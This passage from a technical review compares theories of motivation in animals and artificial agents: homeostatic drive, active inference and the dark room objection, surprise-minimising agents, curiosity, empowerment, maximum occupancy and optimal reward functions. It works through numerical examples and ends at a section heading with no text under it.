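Z is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Surprise is then the drive plus a constant. This constant cancels when we subtract the surprise after an outcome from the surprise before it, so homeostatic reward, which is the fall in drive, equals the fall in surprise.

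Body temperature makes a good example. If the probability of a temperature T follows a bell curve with a mean of 37 °C and a standard deviation of σ, its surprise is

$$-\ln p(T) = \frac{(T-37)^2}{2\sigma^2} + \ln\big(\sigma\sqrt{2\pi}\big)$$

This is a squared-distance drive. With σ = 0.5, the surprise is 0.23 at 37 °C, 2.23 at 38 °C and 8.23 at 39 °C. Cooling from 39 °C to 38 °C gives a reward of 6, and cooling from 38 °C to 37 °C gives a reward of 2, the same pattern as for hunger.

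The bell curve also helps with the units problem in the original drive formula, because dividing by σ removes the units. *Allostatic Self-efficacy*, a paper on fatigue and depression, defines set points as the means of an organism's prior beliefs about its body, and the range compatible with life as their variance. Blood oxygen has a very narrow distribution, so a small departure is very surprising, while blood pressure can vary more. A researcher could try to estimate these widths from healthy animals, but would need to be careful, since a variable may vary little simply because it is easy to regulate.

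With several needs, the simplest version of the identity predicts different behaviour from Keramati and Gutkin's preferred drive. If each need has its own independent bell curve, the surprises add. A rat that is 3 units short of both food and water then has a drive of 9 + 9 = 18 (taking 2σ² as 1), and a unit of food reduces it to 4 + 9 = 13. The reward is 5, the same as if the rat weren't thirsty, whereas in Keramati and Gutkin's version thirst cut the reward to about 2.9. We can recover their result by choosing a distribution in which the needs are not independent. But we can turn almost any drive into a distribution this way, so we can't use the identity to decide which distribution is right.

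### How active inference chooses actions

An animal that is deciding what to do hasn't yet observed the results, so it can't calculate their free energy. Active inference has it estimate the expected free energy, G, of each policy (here, a planned sequence of actions). Kiefer (2025), in *Intrinsic motivation as constrained entropy maximization*, explains the standard form, which for one time step is

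$$G(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\big[-\ln P(o)\big] - \mathbb{E}\big[D_{KL}\big(Q(s\mid o,\pi)\,\|\,Q(s\mid\pi)\big)\big]$$

(The last line of Kiefer's own derivation has the wrong sign on the first term, but the line before it agrees with this.)

P(o) is a distribution over the observations the agent prefers, so the first term is small when the policy will probably lead to those observations. The second term is the information gain, or how much the agent expects its beliefs about hidden states to change. The agent minimises G, so it will accept a less preferred outcome if it can learn enough from it. Some theories of curiosity use information gain as a reward by itself.

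Suppose a rat can visit one of two water spouts. The old spout works on 80% of visits, at random, and the rat knows this. The new spout either always works or never works, and the rat considers these equally likely. One visit to the new spout will show which is true, an information gain of ln 2, or about 0.69. A visit to the old one teaches the rat nothing. The table gives G (rounded) for a rat whose preference distribution assigns drinking a probability of 0.8, and for a thirstier rat whose distribution assigns it 0.99.

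| Preference for drinking | Spout | Expected surprise | Information gain | G |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | Old | 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 0.8 | New | 0.92 | 0.69 | 0.22 |
| 0.99 | Old | 0.93 | 0 | 0.93 |
| 0.99 | New | 2.31 | 0.69 | 1.61 |

The mildly thirsty rat favours the new spout, even though it is less likely to get a drink there, while the very thirsty rat favours the old one. Neither choice is certain, because in the theory an agent chooses each policy with a probability proportional to e^(−G) (Kiefer's full version includes other terms). The mildly thirsty rat would visit the new spout about 57% of the time.

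### The dark room

*The Dark Room Problem* (Sun and Firestone, 2020) presents an objection to predictive processing, a family of theories in which the mind's core aim is to minimise errors in its predictions. If animals want to avoid surprise, it is unclear why they don't find a dark, silent room and stay there. Few places produce fewer prediction errors than an empty room, yet people find long stays in one unbearable.

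Someone who only minimises surprise would have no reason to leave the room when they got hungry, because hunger there is easy to predict. Sun and Firestone quote the philosopher Colin Klein, who writes that "predicting hunger is not the same as being motivated by it". Someone could lie there with their eyes shut and correctly predict that they would get hungrier and hungrier and then die.

Schwartenbeck and colleagues think the objection misunderstands surprise. An animal's surprise depends on its model, and natural selection has given that model prior beliefs that the animal won't have low blood sugar or be dehydrated. Starving in a dark room is therefore very surprising in the technical sense, even if the sensations are predictable. *Free-energy minimization in joint agent-environment systems* points out that people don't expect to spend long periods in dark rooms, "although a bat might",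 so what counts as surprising also varies between species.

This gives the animal a reason to leave, but Sun and Firestone worry that it makes the theory empty. They compare it with an exchange between B. F. Skinner and Noam Chomsky about behaviourism. Chomsky observed that people talk to themselves when nobody is there to reward them, and Skinner answered that they find it self-reinforcing. Chomsky replied that if "reinforcing" can cover anything a person does, it explains nothing. In the same way, a theorist could explain dancing by saying that people predict they won't stay still, and giving to charity by saying that they predict they will do good deeds.

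A related problem is that the animal can remove a mismatch in two ways. A thirsty person who predicts that she will drink can find water or, perhaps more easily, stop predicting it. If she couldn't revise the prediction, she would have to find water, but people on religious fasts and hunger strikes do seem to revise it.

In *Controlled Optimism*, Van de Cruys, Friston and Clark (2020) reply that some predictions are usefully optimistic. An animal keeps expecting adequate blood glucose during a famine, and this expectation drives it to look for food. Expectations differ in precision, the confidence the agent places in them, and some bodily expectations have high precision from birth. In a hunger striker, social or ideological expectations temporarily have higher precision than bodily ones. Van de Cruys and colleagues also claim that the theory is testable, because once we specify an organism's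 body, niche and initial expectations, everything else has to follow from minimising long-term prediction error.

I think this answers the charge of emptiness only for cases where someone specifies the expectations before looking at the behaviour.

 For body temperature, physiologists can do that. For dancing and charity, nobody seems to have done it yet.

### Preferences as set points

The reply to the dark-room objection depends on the animal having two distributions, a forecast and a fixed expectation. Suppose it has been in the room long enough for its blood glucose to fall from 5 units to 3. Its forecast is accurate, so a reading of 3 is hardly surprising relative to the forecast. But if its fixed expectation is a bell curve with a mean of 5 and a standard deviation of 0.5, the surprise at 3 is 8 nats higher than at 5. Only the fixed expectation gives the animal a reason to leave, and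 it does so by acting as a weighted set point, which specifies a target and how much departures from it matter.

Proponents of active inference are fairly open about this. Kiefer writes that the preference distribution models homeostatic set points and can function like an explicit reward. In *Active Inference, homeostatic regulation and adaptive behavioural control*, Pezzulo and colleagues (2015) say that what their theory calls beliefs correspond to the "drives" and "goals" of research on animal learning, and suggest that evolution may have shaped the initial beliefs. Precision also does the same job as a weight, since for a bell curve it is 1/σ².

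Kiefer adds that a separate preference distribution is not essential. In some versions, the agent prefers whatever its ordinary model of the world predicts once it averages over its possible actions. But this seems to work only if some of the model's expectations resist learning. If the model learned freely from experience, an animal that had been hungry for most of its life would come to expect hunger and would no longer have a reason to look for food.

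### When the agent's own history sets the target

Berseth, Geng and colleagues (2019), in *SMiRL*, built artificial agents with no fixed preferences at all. At each step, the agent fits a probability distribution to the states it has visited so far in the current episode, and its reward for the next state is the logarithm of that state's probability:

$$r_t = \log p_{\theta_{t-1}}(s_t)$$

Here θ stands for the parameters of the fitted distribution, such as its mean and variance. Familiar states give more reward than unfamiliar ones. Each visit changes the distribution and therefore all later rewards, so the agent's policy receives θ and the number of steps so far as inputs. This lets the agent learn to accept surprise now to reach a place where less will surprise it later.

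In the video game Tetris, blocks keep falling and the game ends if they pile up too high. Berseth and colleagues trained an agent to minimise surprise in the game. Clearing rows serves that goal because it keeps the board looking much as it did before. After 3,000 rounds of training, the agent played almost perfectly and never lost, matching an agent trained directly to avoid losing. Agents rewarded for novelty made ever more varied piles of blocks, and their scores got worse. In other simulations, surprise-minimising agents dodged fireballs, and a two-legged figure learned to brace itself at the edge of a cliff.

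These environments are unstable, meaning that surprising things happen whatever the agent does. Berseth and colleagues measured this by comparing the entropy of the states that different agents visited. In Tetris, the surprise-minimising agent's entropy was 11.9 below that of an agent acting at random, while a novelty-seeking agent's was only 1.5 above it. In Berzerk, an Atari game, the surprise-minimising agent's was only 2.9 below and the novelty-seeking agent's was 17.2 above. Doing very little in Berzerk is already close to the least surprising policy available, so the agent learns little from the reward. Berseth and colleagues expect their method to do poorly in most Atari games for this reason, so the dark room is a practical limitation of the method as well as a philosophical objection.

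Even in an unstable environment, the agent may fail to find the calmest place. In a simulated haunted house, enemies chased the agent, which could escape to a safe room only by finding doors that changed position between episodes. With only the reward for low surprise, the agent didn't explore enough to reach the room. When Berseth and colleagues added a bonus for visiting rarely seen states, it learned to search for the doors, accepting more surprise early on to have much less later.

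An agent of this kind regulates itself, but to no particular level. For example, if its body temperature has so far stayed around 35 °C, with a standard deviation of 0.5 °C, moving to 37 °C would reduce its reward by 8 units. An agent with a fixed set point of 37 °C would gain 8 units from the same move. The first agent would still move to 37 °C if it could hold that temperature steadily enough to make up for the initial loss, but it would move to 33 °C for the same reason. If it could sense hunger, it would have some reason to leave the dark room, because worsening hunger would keep reaching levels that it had rarely experienced. It would try to restore its usual level of hunger, whether or not that level was healthy.

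Berseth and colleagues can also give the agent a target by adding chosen states to its history before it starts. When they added an image of a checkerboard to a Tetris agent's history, it arranged its blocks to resemble the image. Adding eight recorded walks to a simulated walker's history made it learn faster and fall less. With enough of these states in the history, the agent's density acts much like a set point, at least until new experience outweighs them. *Modulation of viability signals for self-regulatory control* (Ovalle and Lucas, 2020) takes a related approach, using active inference with an agent that learns its own preference distribution.

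### The charge that drive functions are unprincipled

Morville, Friston and colleagues (2018) argue in *The Homeostatic Logic of Reward* that active inference is a better theory of how animals regulate energy than control theory or reinforcement learning. They say the older approaches rely on "circular definitions" or "unprincipled drive functions", or ignore "environmental volatility", and that active inference can avoid these faults.

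Keramati and Gutkin complain that behaviourists said animals seek reward and then defined reward as whatever animals seek. To avoid this circularity, they define reward by its effect on physiological stability, which researchers can observe independently. This seems to work for temperature or blood salt, but not when a theorist infers the set point from the behaviour it is supposed to explain. Inferring a preference distribution from behaviour has the same problem.

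The objection to the drive function is stronger, since Keramati and Gutkin chose its exponents to produce particular effects. But choosing D amounts to choosing a distribution, so active inference needs the same choice. A defender could argue for the bell curve because it assumes least given a variable's mean and variance. That would be a principled choice, but applying it to each need separately means that thirst no longer affects the value of food, as experimenters have found it does in animals. The defender could then say that dry food makes thirst worse, so it is less useful to a thirsty rat. This may be right, and experimenters could test it by offering food that contains plenty of water. If it is wrong, the defender has to choose a more complicated distribution, which again has free parameters.

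Volatility is the rate at which the rules of the environment change. An animal should learn quickly when a spout's reliability changes often, and slowly when it is stable. A learner that always updates its values by the same fraction cannot do this, but an agent that tracks its own uncertainty can. This is an advantage, but it concerns how the animal learns, and a learner that tracks volatility could still use homeostatic reward.

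In 2019 two of the critics, Hulme and Morville, joined Gutkin to review the competing theories. Their review, *Neurocomputational theories of homeostatic control*, describes regulation within survivable bounds as something agents do to maximise fitness.

### Where the predictions differ

The theories often describe the same behaviour in different terms. *Modeling the effects of motivation on choice and learning* extends Keramati and Gutkin's theory to circuits in the basal ganglia, a group of brain regions involved in choosing actions. It then gives the same model a probabilistic interpretation in which both choice and learning minimise surprise, without changing the model's behaviour. Keramati and Gutkin also predict that an animal choosing between two options with the same net effect will prefer the one that reduces its deviation first and increases it afterwards. An animal minimising total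 surprise over time would have the same preference, so testing this prediction wouldn't distinguish the theories.

They do disagree about the value of information. Suppose the rat with the two spouts has learned that a tone means this is its last visit before both disappear. After the tone, finding out whether the new spout works is useless. A rat that maximises homeostatic reward should choose the old spout, which is more likely to give it a drink, while a rat that minimises expected free energy should still choose the new one if it is only mildly thirsty. An earlier visit would not distinguish the two theories well, because a reward-maximising rat might also try the new spout then, in the hope of using it later. If the rat did choose the new spout after the tone, this would be evidence for some kind of information bonus, but one could add such a bonus to homeostatic reward without adopting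 the rest of active inference.

Expected free energy and homeostatic reward could also differ on timing. Expected free energy adds up the surprise at every step, so it favours a direct route even without discounting, while homeostatic reward needs discounting to do so. They can also disagree about short episodes. With γ = 0.9, homeostatic reward favoured a path with drives 4, 3, 1 over one with drives 4, 0, 2. If surprise equals drive and neither path offers any information, expected free energy favours the second path, because its drives after the start add up to 2 instead of 4. This difference would shrink over a longer life.

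Versions of active inference can also make conflicting predictions. In Schwartenbeck and colleagues' version, a policy has a higher value the more closely the distribution of its likely outcomes matches the distribution of desired ones. If a rat's preferred distribution gives drinking a probability of 0.8, a spout that works 80% of the time matches it exactly, so the rat should prefer that spout to one that always works. Under the formula for G above, the rat should prefer the reliable spout, whose G is 0.22, compared with 0.50 for the unreliable one. *Curious Inferences* (Seth, Millidge and colleagues, 2020) makes the general point that different free-energy formulas have different properties, which experimenters can distinguish.

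Evidence from the brain might help, since dopamine has a different role in each theory. In Keramati and Gutkin's theory, the animal learns from a reward prediction error, which dopamine neurons presumably carry. Schwartenbeck and colleagues instead report that changes in an agent's confidence in its policies resemble dopamine activity in many respects. An experiment that changed a rat's confidence in its policies but not its expected reward could help to tell the theories apart, though only if proponents of both stated their predictions about dopamine before seeing the results.

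## Curiosity, empowerment and occupancy

Active inference adds information gain to an animal's preferences, but information gain can also be the only reward, which makes an agent curious without giving it set points. Empowerment and occupancy don't use set points either. All three objectives give a well-fed animal a reason to act, which homeostatic reward mostly doesn't.

### Curiosity and the noisy screen

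Keller, Kutscher and colleagues (2026), in *Building World Models from Intrinsic Motivation*, count as curiosity any reward based on the errors, uncertainty or learning progress of an agent's internal model. In the simplest version, the agent predicts what it will observe after an action, and its reward is the size of its mistake:

$$r_t = \lVert o_{t+1} - \hat{o}_{t+1} \rVert^2$$

Here o is the observation and ô is what the agent predicted from its current state and action. This agent explores because unfamiliar things are hard to predict, and it loses interest in each thing as it learns to predict it.

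Some things never become predictable, though. Suppose a room contains a toy with a light that follows a pattern, and a screen on which every pixel turns black (0) or white (1) at random. The best prediction for a pixel is 0.5, so the squared error is 0.25 every time. The error for the toy also starts at 0.25, but falls to 0.15, 0.08, 0.03 and 0 over successive visits. From the second visit onwards the screen gives more reward than the toy, and the agent ends up watching it for ever, which researchers call the noisy TV problem.

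Learning progress avoids the trap by rewarding the fall in error:

$$r_t = E_{\text{before}} - E_{\text{after}}$$

The toy now gives rewards of 0.10, 0.07, 0.05 and 0.03, and the screen gives nothing. The agent plays with the toy until it has mastered it.

This is Keramati and Gutkin's formula with prediction error in place of the drive, and it has similar consequences. The rewards from the toy add up to 0.25, the agent's starting error on it, and the agent can never get more than that from it. In a world that doesn't change, an agent rewarded only for progress eventually has no reason to do anything. As with hunger, the designer must also penalise forgetting, or the agent could forget the toy and relearn it indefinitely. The two errors must come from the same situation, or walking from the screen into a dark room would count as progress. Even then, an agent may give up on a difficult subject,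 because a long period without progress looks just like noise.

Information gain rewards the change in the agent's beliefs, D_KL(new beliefs ‖ old beliefs). Suppose a pixel turns white with some fixed probability, and the agent initially considers every probability equally likely. It expects to gain about 0.19 nats from the first frame (a nat is about 1.44 bits). After 100 frames, half of them white, it expects to gain only about 0.005 nats from the next. Information gain can rarely be calculated exactly, so programmers often train several models on the same experience and reward the agent for going where the models disagree. On the noisy screen, all the models should end up predicting 0.5 and stop disagreeing.

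In their review of these theories, *How Intrinsic Motivation Underlies Embodied Open-Ended Behavior*, Moreno-Bote, Haefner and colleagues (2026) nevertheless list the noisy TV as a paradox for information gain, because someone who doesn't know that the screen is random might watch it for ever in case it contains a hidden message. This seems possible only if the person never runs out of hypotheses. Someone choosing between a thousand possible codes can gain at most about 10 bits, and should expect to get bored.

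Keller and colleagues trained simulated agents with 24 intrinsic rewards and measured how well the resulting models of the world supported tasks that the agents had not trained for. Curiosity did best overall. On 25 movement tasks, many of the agents matched one trained on the task's own reward. In a video game about gathering and crafting, the best agent reached 51% of the performance of one trained on the game's own reward. Plain prediction error did very well there despite the noisy TV problem, probably because the game contains too little pure noise for the problem to matter much. These results show which rewards produce useful models, so they might explain why evolution would favour curiosity, but they don't show which kind of curiosity animals have.

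### Empowerment

Empowerment is the capacity of the channel from an agent's actions to its later states. An engineer would measure a telephone line the same way, by asking how much information someone at one end could possibly send to the other. For a sequence of n actions,

$$C(s) = \max_{p(a^n)} I(A^n; S_{t+n}) = \max_{p(a^n)} \big[ H(S_{t+n}) - H(S_{t+n} \mid A^n) \big]$$

I is the mutual information and H is entropy, a measure of unpredictability. H(S) is high when the agent could end up in many different states. The formula subtracts H(S | A), the part of this variety that the agent's actions don't determine. The maximum is over all the ways the agent could choose its actions, so empowerment depends on where the agent is, not on what it actually does there.

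Take a grid cell with four moves that lead to four different neighbours. If the agent chooses evenly, H(S) is log₂ 4 = 2 bits. Each move has a certain result, so H(S | A) is 0 and the empowerment is 2 bits. In a sealed dead end, where every move leaves the agent in the same place, both terms are 0 and so is the empowerment. (A dead end that the agent can walk back out of has 1 bit, because the agent can leave or stay.)

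Noise reduces empowerment. If the floor is so slippery that each move sends the agent to a random neighbour, H(S) is still 2 bits, but H(S | A) is also 2 bits, so empowerment is 0. If each move works 70% of the time and otherwise sends the agent to one of the other three neighbours at random, empowerment is about 0.64 bits. An empowerment-seeking agent ignores the noisy screen because its actions don't affect the picture.

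Empowerment takes much more computation as the agent looks further ahead. In an open grid, the 16 possible sequences of two moves lead to only 9 different cells, so the two-step empowerment is log₂ 9 ≈ 3.17 bits, rather than the 4 bits we would get by adding the single steps. Because empowerment doesn't add up from one step to the next, an agent can't compute it recursively, as it can with return, and has to consider whole sequences of actions. With five actions, there are 3,125 sequences of five steps and nearly 10 million of ten.

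An empowerment-seeking agent usually moves to the most empowered state within reach and tries to stay there. In an empty room, that state is near the middle. Staying there keeps the agent's options open, as Kiefer puts it, but the agent has no reason to use them. Empowerment also doesn't depend on whether the outcomes are good. A ledge above four different fatal pits has an empowerment of 2 bits, since the agent can choose which pit to fall into. With a horizon of two or more steps, the agent would prefer the open grid, but only because it offers more outcomes.

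### Maximum occupancy

Ramírez-Ruiz, Grytskyy and colleagues (2024), in *Complex behavior from intrinsic motivation to occupy future action-state path space*, propose that an agent's goal is to use its options. Under their maximum occupancy principle, the agent maximises the discounted entropy of its future actions and the states that result:

$$V_\pi(s) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t \big(\alpha\, H(A \mid s_t) + \beta\, H(S' \mid s_t, a_t)\big)\right]$$

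H(A | s) is the entropy of the agent's own choices in state s, and H(S' | s, a) is the entropy of the next state after it takes action a. The weights α and β determine how much each counts. Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues mostly set β to 0, so that only the variety of actions matters. The agent then gets a reward of −ln π(a | s) for taking action a, where π is its policy. An action it takes half the time earns a reward of 0.69, and one it takes 10% of the time earns 2.3.

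They prove that this logarithm is the only measure, up to a constant factor, that gives more weight to rarer actions and transitions, changes smoothly with probability, and adds up along a path. So a measure of occupancy with these properties has to be entropy. The proof does not show whether animals maximise it.

With α = 1, β = 0 and actions that have certain results, the best policy satisfies

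$$V(s) = \ln \sum_a e^{\gamma V(s_a)}, \qquad \pi(a \mid s) \propto e^{\gamma V(s_a)}$$

where s_a is the state that action a leads to. The agent takes each action with a probability that depends on how much variety it makes possible later.

The agent tends to survive because the theory represents death as a state in which it can do only one thing for ever. A single option has an entropy of 0, so the value of being dead is 0. A safe agent with four choices at every step has a value of ln 4 / (1 − γ), or about 13.9 with γ = 0.9. Suppose it comes to a ledge where three moves keep it safe and the fourth kills it. The weight e^(γV) is 4⁹ = 262,144 for each safe move and 1 for the fatal one, so the agent steps off the ledge about once in 786,000 visits. A more impatient agent, with γ = 0.5, has weights of 4 and 1 and steps off about once in 13 visits.

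Food matters for the same reason. Suppose the agent has enough energy for one more move, only one of its four moves leads to food, and the state after eating has a value of 10. The move to the food has a weight of e⁹ ≈ 8,100 and each of the other moves has a weight of 1, so the agent goes to the food 99.96% of the time. Once it has eaten, all four moves lead to states with similar values and it wanders almost at random. This behaviour looks like hunger followed by satisfaction, although the agent never gets a reward for eating.

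Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues simulated an agent like this in an arena with four rooms and a food source in each. It visited all four rooms and eventually reached every location unless the portions of food were small. Another agent was rewarded for food, with enough random actions added to make it survive equally long, and it spent most of its time near one source. An agent that moved completely at random died early. In another simulation, a mouse had to lure a cat away from food by running round an obstacle. The occupancy-maximising mouse ran clockwise and anticlockwise about equally often, while one rewarded for staying alive ran clockwise 90% of the time. *Playful and Exploratory Behavior from the Maximum Occupancy Principle* reports that such agents also play with objects and use them as tools to reach more space.

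An agent following the principle can also get trapped in what Moreno-Bote and colleagues call the grand roulette, a casino game with so many possible bets that the agent would play it for ever. Noise also attracts the agent if β is greater than 0. Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues made one of the four rooms noisy, so that an agent inside it moved to a random neighbouring location whatever it did. Agents with a larger β spent more time there, although far-sighted ones stayed away because they couldn't reliably get food there.

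Another problem is that action entropy counts choices that make no difference. The table compares the objectives for an agent facing a panel of four buttons, with β set to 0.

| Panel | Prediction error | Learning progress | Empowerment | Greatest action entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each button lights its own lamp, which the agent hasn't learned yet | High | Positive | 2 bits | 2 bits |
| The same panel after learning | 0 | 0 | 2 bits | 2 bits |
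| A random lamp lights whichever button the agent presses | High | 0 | 0 | 2 bits |
| The buttons do nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 bits |

An occupancy-maximising agent gets as much reward from the broken panel as from the working one, and would get more from a broken panel with ten buttons. The theory's predictions therefore depend on how the modeller divides behaviour into actions, much as the drive formula depends on the choice of units.

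The treatment of death is also an assumption. Kiefer argues that a real body decays into many possible states when it dies, so an agent that only maximised entropy ought to seek death. He thinks the theory has a hidden constraint, because dividing the world into actions and states presupposes an agent that continues to exist. With β = 0 the agent still avoids death, but only because the modeller chose to count the agent's choices and not the decay of its body. The result also depends on how the reward is defined. When Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues reward the agent for closeness to a uniformly random policy instead of for entropy, a random walk earns the maximum of 0 at every step. Death also earns 0, so the agent no longer avoids it. Still, assuming that a dead animal has no choices is weaker than assuming that animals have a separate set point for temperature, salt and every other regulated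 variable.

### How the theories compare

*Empowerment, Free Energy Principle and Maximum Occupancy Principle Compared* (Moreno-Bote and Ramirez-Ruiz, 2023) tested the three theories in two simulations, a grid world and a cart that has to balance a pole. In both, the agent can see everything relevant. The empowerment and free-energy agents kept to a small set of states and actions, while the occupancy agent explored the grid and swung the pole as if it were dancing.

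Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues ran similar tests and explain the results. The empowerment agent in their grid looked five steps ahead and alternated between the middle of the room and the food. In the pole test, where an agent fails if the pole tilts more than 36°, empowerment favours the upright position because small pushes from there can send the pole in very different directions. Moreno-Bote and Ramirez-Ruiz found that empowerment generally prefers points of unstable balance. The free-energy agent settled into a fixed routine because it had a set of preferred states and, in the version they used, an optimal policy that is random only where there are ties. A poster by Moreno-Bote, Ferro and Ramírez-Ruiz, with the same title as the 2023 paper, reports that a tiny preference for a food source was enough to produce this routine.

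These tests probably understate what active inference can do. Kiefer points out that information gain has no effect when the agent can already see everything, and argues that a fuller version of the theory also maximises the entropy of the agent's policies. Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues prove that, in a deterministic world with discounting, their free-energy agent is equivalent to one that gets a reward of 1 for every step it stays alive. This agent has little in common with an animal that regulates its temperature and blood salt, so the agent's dull behaviour is weak evidence about homeostasis.

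*Belief-Based Maximum Occupancy Principle and Active Inference* (Mylonas and Moreno-Bote, 2026) removes one of these limitations by hiding some information from the agent. The environment is a 5 × 5 grid with food sources in opposite corners, eight moves apart. At each step, a full source has a 20% chance of emptying and an empty one has a 20% chance of refilling (in one version, visits also deplete the source). The agent can tell whether a source is full only by standing on it. It stores up to 30 units of energy, uses one per step, and gains 15 from a meal. The active inference agent's only preference is to avoid running out of energy.

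The occupancy agent travelled between the two sources, exploring when it had more than about 15 units of energy and heading for food when it had less. The active inference agent stayed near one source, since that corner supplied both food and information. The empowerment agent also stayed near one source, because it looked only five steps ahead and the other source was too far away to affect its choices.

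Mylonas and Moreno-Bote also varied how strictly the active inference agent chose the policy with the lowest expected free energy. At the loosest setting, the agent spread its time about as widely as if it had spent equal time in 15 of the 25 cells. At the strictest setting, this fell to the equivalent of 2 cells, but the agent lived longer. At an intermediate setting, the two agents' choices were about equally random and they lived for similar lengths of time, but the occupancy agent moved between the sources 13.3 times per thousand steps, compared with 3.8 for the active inference agent. The difference in their behaviour therefore isn't due only to one agent acting more randomly.

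This is a fairer test than the 2023 one, but the occupancy theory still had an advantage. The only uncertainty in this world is about the food, and Mylonas and Moreno-Bote expect that an active inference agent would explore widely in a world with more to find out. They also judge the agents partly by how widely the agents spread over the grid, which is close to what the occupancy agent maximises. Moreno-Bote helped to develop the occupancy principle and co-wrote all of these comparisons, so an independent comparison would be useful.

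In their 2026 review, Moreno-Bote and colleagues present the theories as variations on the occupancy formula. In the notation used here, a negative β makes the agent prefer predictable results, which approximates empowerment. A very large β, with the agent's beliefs as its states, approximates information gain, and a large β plus a reward for being near preferred states gives the free-energy principle. The approximation to empowerment is poor when the buttons on the panel do nothing. The result of pressing them is then certain, so β has no effect and the formula still gives 2 bits, while the true empowerment is 0. It therefore seems premature to treat these theories as one theory with different settings.

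### Is need the end or the constraint?

Homeostatic theorists treat exploration either as serving bodily needs or as a separate motive that works alongside them. Yoshida and colleagues take the second view. Moreno-Bote and colleagues instead propose that a single permanent objective, such as occupying as many paths as possible, produces temporary drives like thirst, which in turn produce goals such as walking to a particular well. In their account, thirst signals that the animal is approaching a state with no further choices, and pain and fatigue do the same for damaged joints and muscles.

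One of their arguments is that something must decide between competing drives, something else must govern that, and so on without end unless there is one overall objective. But Keramati and Gutkin's drive combines all the needs into a single number, so homeostasis can supply an overall objective too, at least for bodily needs. They also argue, more convincingly, that an agent maximising a fixed reward ends up with a fixed policy, whereas healthy animals keep varying their behaviour. A homeostatic agent's behaviour changes as it gets hungry and thirsty, but once it has learned the best policy it has no reason to vary its route to the water.

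Both theories predict that a hungry animal will go to its food, so watching hungry animals won't show which theory is right. A better test is an animal that has everything it needs, with food and water always within reach and no predators. The theories predict the following for such an animal.

| Objective | In a new enclosure | After weeks in the same enclosure |
|---|---|---|
| Homeostasis, with future needs certain to be met | Rest | Rest |
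| Homeostasis, with future needs uncertain | Explore for other sources | Rest, with occasional checks |
| Learning progress | Explore | Rest, once there is nothing left to learn |
| Empowerment | Move to the place with the most options | Stay there |
| Occupancy | Roam widely | Roam widely |

The homeostatic animal rests because it is already at its set points and any effort would move it away from them. Uncertainty can make exploring worthwhile. Suppose that exploring raises the animal's drive to 1 for a single step, which lowers its return by 0.1 with γ = 0.9. Suppose too that the water may fail ten steps later, and that an animal with no alternative would then spend five steps at a drive of 9 before finding one. That would lower its return by about 1.3, so the animal should explore now if the chance of failure is more than about 8%. If the water would instead fail 40 steps later, the loss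 is only 0.05, and the animal shouldn't explore yet even if the failure is certain.

Some animals explore even when they are well fed. Moreno-Bote and colleagues mention rats that preferred exploring mazes to staying in a home cage with free food. A homeostatic theorist could reply that food was rarely so dependable for the rats' ancestors, so they evolved a taste for exploring. This is plausible, but it changes the meaning of "objective", because bodily need becomes part of the reason selection favoured exploration, while the rat itself is rewarded by something other than a fall in its drive. Both sides could then be partly right, since the rat would be exploring out of a curiosity that evolved partly because of bodily need.

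The occupancy theory has the opposite difficulty, because animals with everything they need also spend a lot of time asleep or lying down. Its defenders can reasonably say that a tired animal rests because fatigue warns of damage. But if they explain every rest by an unseen danger, they invite the same kind of criticism as set-point theorists, who are accused of inventing a need for every activity.

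Variable behaviour in a well-fed animal is also weaker evidence for occupancy than it looks. In Mylonas and Moreno-Bote's simulations, the active inference agent's choices were also most random when it was well fed. A homeostatic animal that makes occasional mistakes would probably show the same pattern, because a mistake does very little harm when the animal is near its set points.

A more informative experiment would confine an animal for a day, with plenty of food, and then release it into a familiar enclosure. If activity is a bodily need with its own set point, the animal should build up a deficit and then move more than usual until it has made this up. Occupancy depends only on the actions and states still open to the animal, so if its energy and surroundings are the same as before, the confinement should not change how much it moves after release.

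## Evolutionary fitness and reward supplied from outside

Rats may find exploring rewarding, like eating and drinking, because it helped their ancestors survive. But an animal could learn very little if its reward were fitness itself.

### Why animals don't learn from fitness

Suppose a rat got a reward of 1 for each descendant and nothing for anything else. The reward would come very late. With a discount factor of γ = 0.99, a birth 1,000 steps after a meal adds only about 0.00004 to the value of that meal, and the rat will have done hundreds of other things since the meal that might equally have led to the birth. The reward would also be rare, and many rats would die without getting it. A rat also can't sense most of its fitness, because it has no way of counting its grandchildren and will usually be dead before its later descendants appear.

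Programs that recommend medical treatment have a similar problem. In *MEDR*, Xu, Habib and colleagues (2026) train such programs on intensive care records. The goal is survival, but each record shows whether the patient survived only at the end of the stay, so it is hard to tell which of many decisions helped. As a proxy for survival, they reward changes that bring the patient's measurements closer to normal, and subtract a penalty for each treatment.

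Natural selection has probably done something similar, by giving animals rewards for things that they can sense now and that tended to help their ancestors reproduce.

### The optimal reward

Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, turned this idea into a definition. The optimal reward function is

$$R^* = \arg\max_{R}\; \mathbb{E}_{e}\,\mathbb{E}_{h}\big[F(h)\big]$$

To evaluate a candidate R, we give it to a learning agent and put the agent in an environment e, drawn at random from those that its kind might meet. The agent spends its whole life learning from R. The fitness function F then scores the history h of that life, but the agent never sees the score. R\* is the candidate with the highest average score over many lives. R\* can encode only what the environments have in common, such as the need for water, so the agent has to learn for itself where the water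 is.

A reward equal to fitness is one of the candidates, so by definition R\* can't do worse than that. Singh and colleagues ran simulations to test whether R\* could do better.

In one of them, an agent lived for 75,000 steps in a 6 × 6 grid, with food in one corner and water in another. Each step on which it wasn't hungry added 1 to its fitness, and a meal kept hunger away for one step. Water added nothing to fitness, but the agent couldn't eat while it was thirsty. After a drink, thirst returned with a probability of 0.1 at each step. Singh and colleagues tried 3,240 reward functions, each of which assigned a number to the four combinations of hunger and thirst. This was the best one:

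| | Thirsty | Not thirsty |
|---|---|---|
| Hungry | −0.05 | −0.01 |
| Not hungry | 1.0 | 0.5 |

A hungry agent loses an extra 0.04 per step for being thirsty, even though thirst has no direct effect on fitness. Every reward function that beat the best fitness-based one penalised thirst in this way. The size of the penalty mattered, because agents that valued water too highly didn't eat often enough. (The bottom row looks odd, since it pays more for being thirsty. But whether thirst returns just after a meal is a matter of chance, so this difference probably had little effect on what the agent learned.)

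### Why the best reward can differ from fitness

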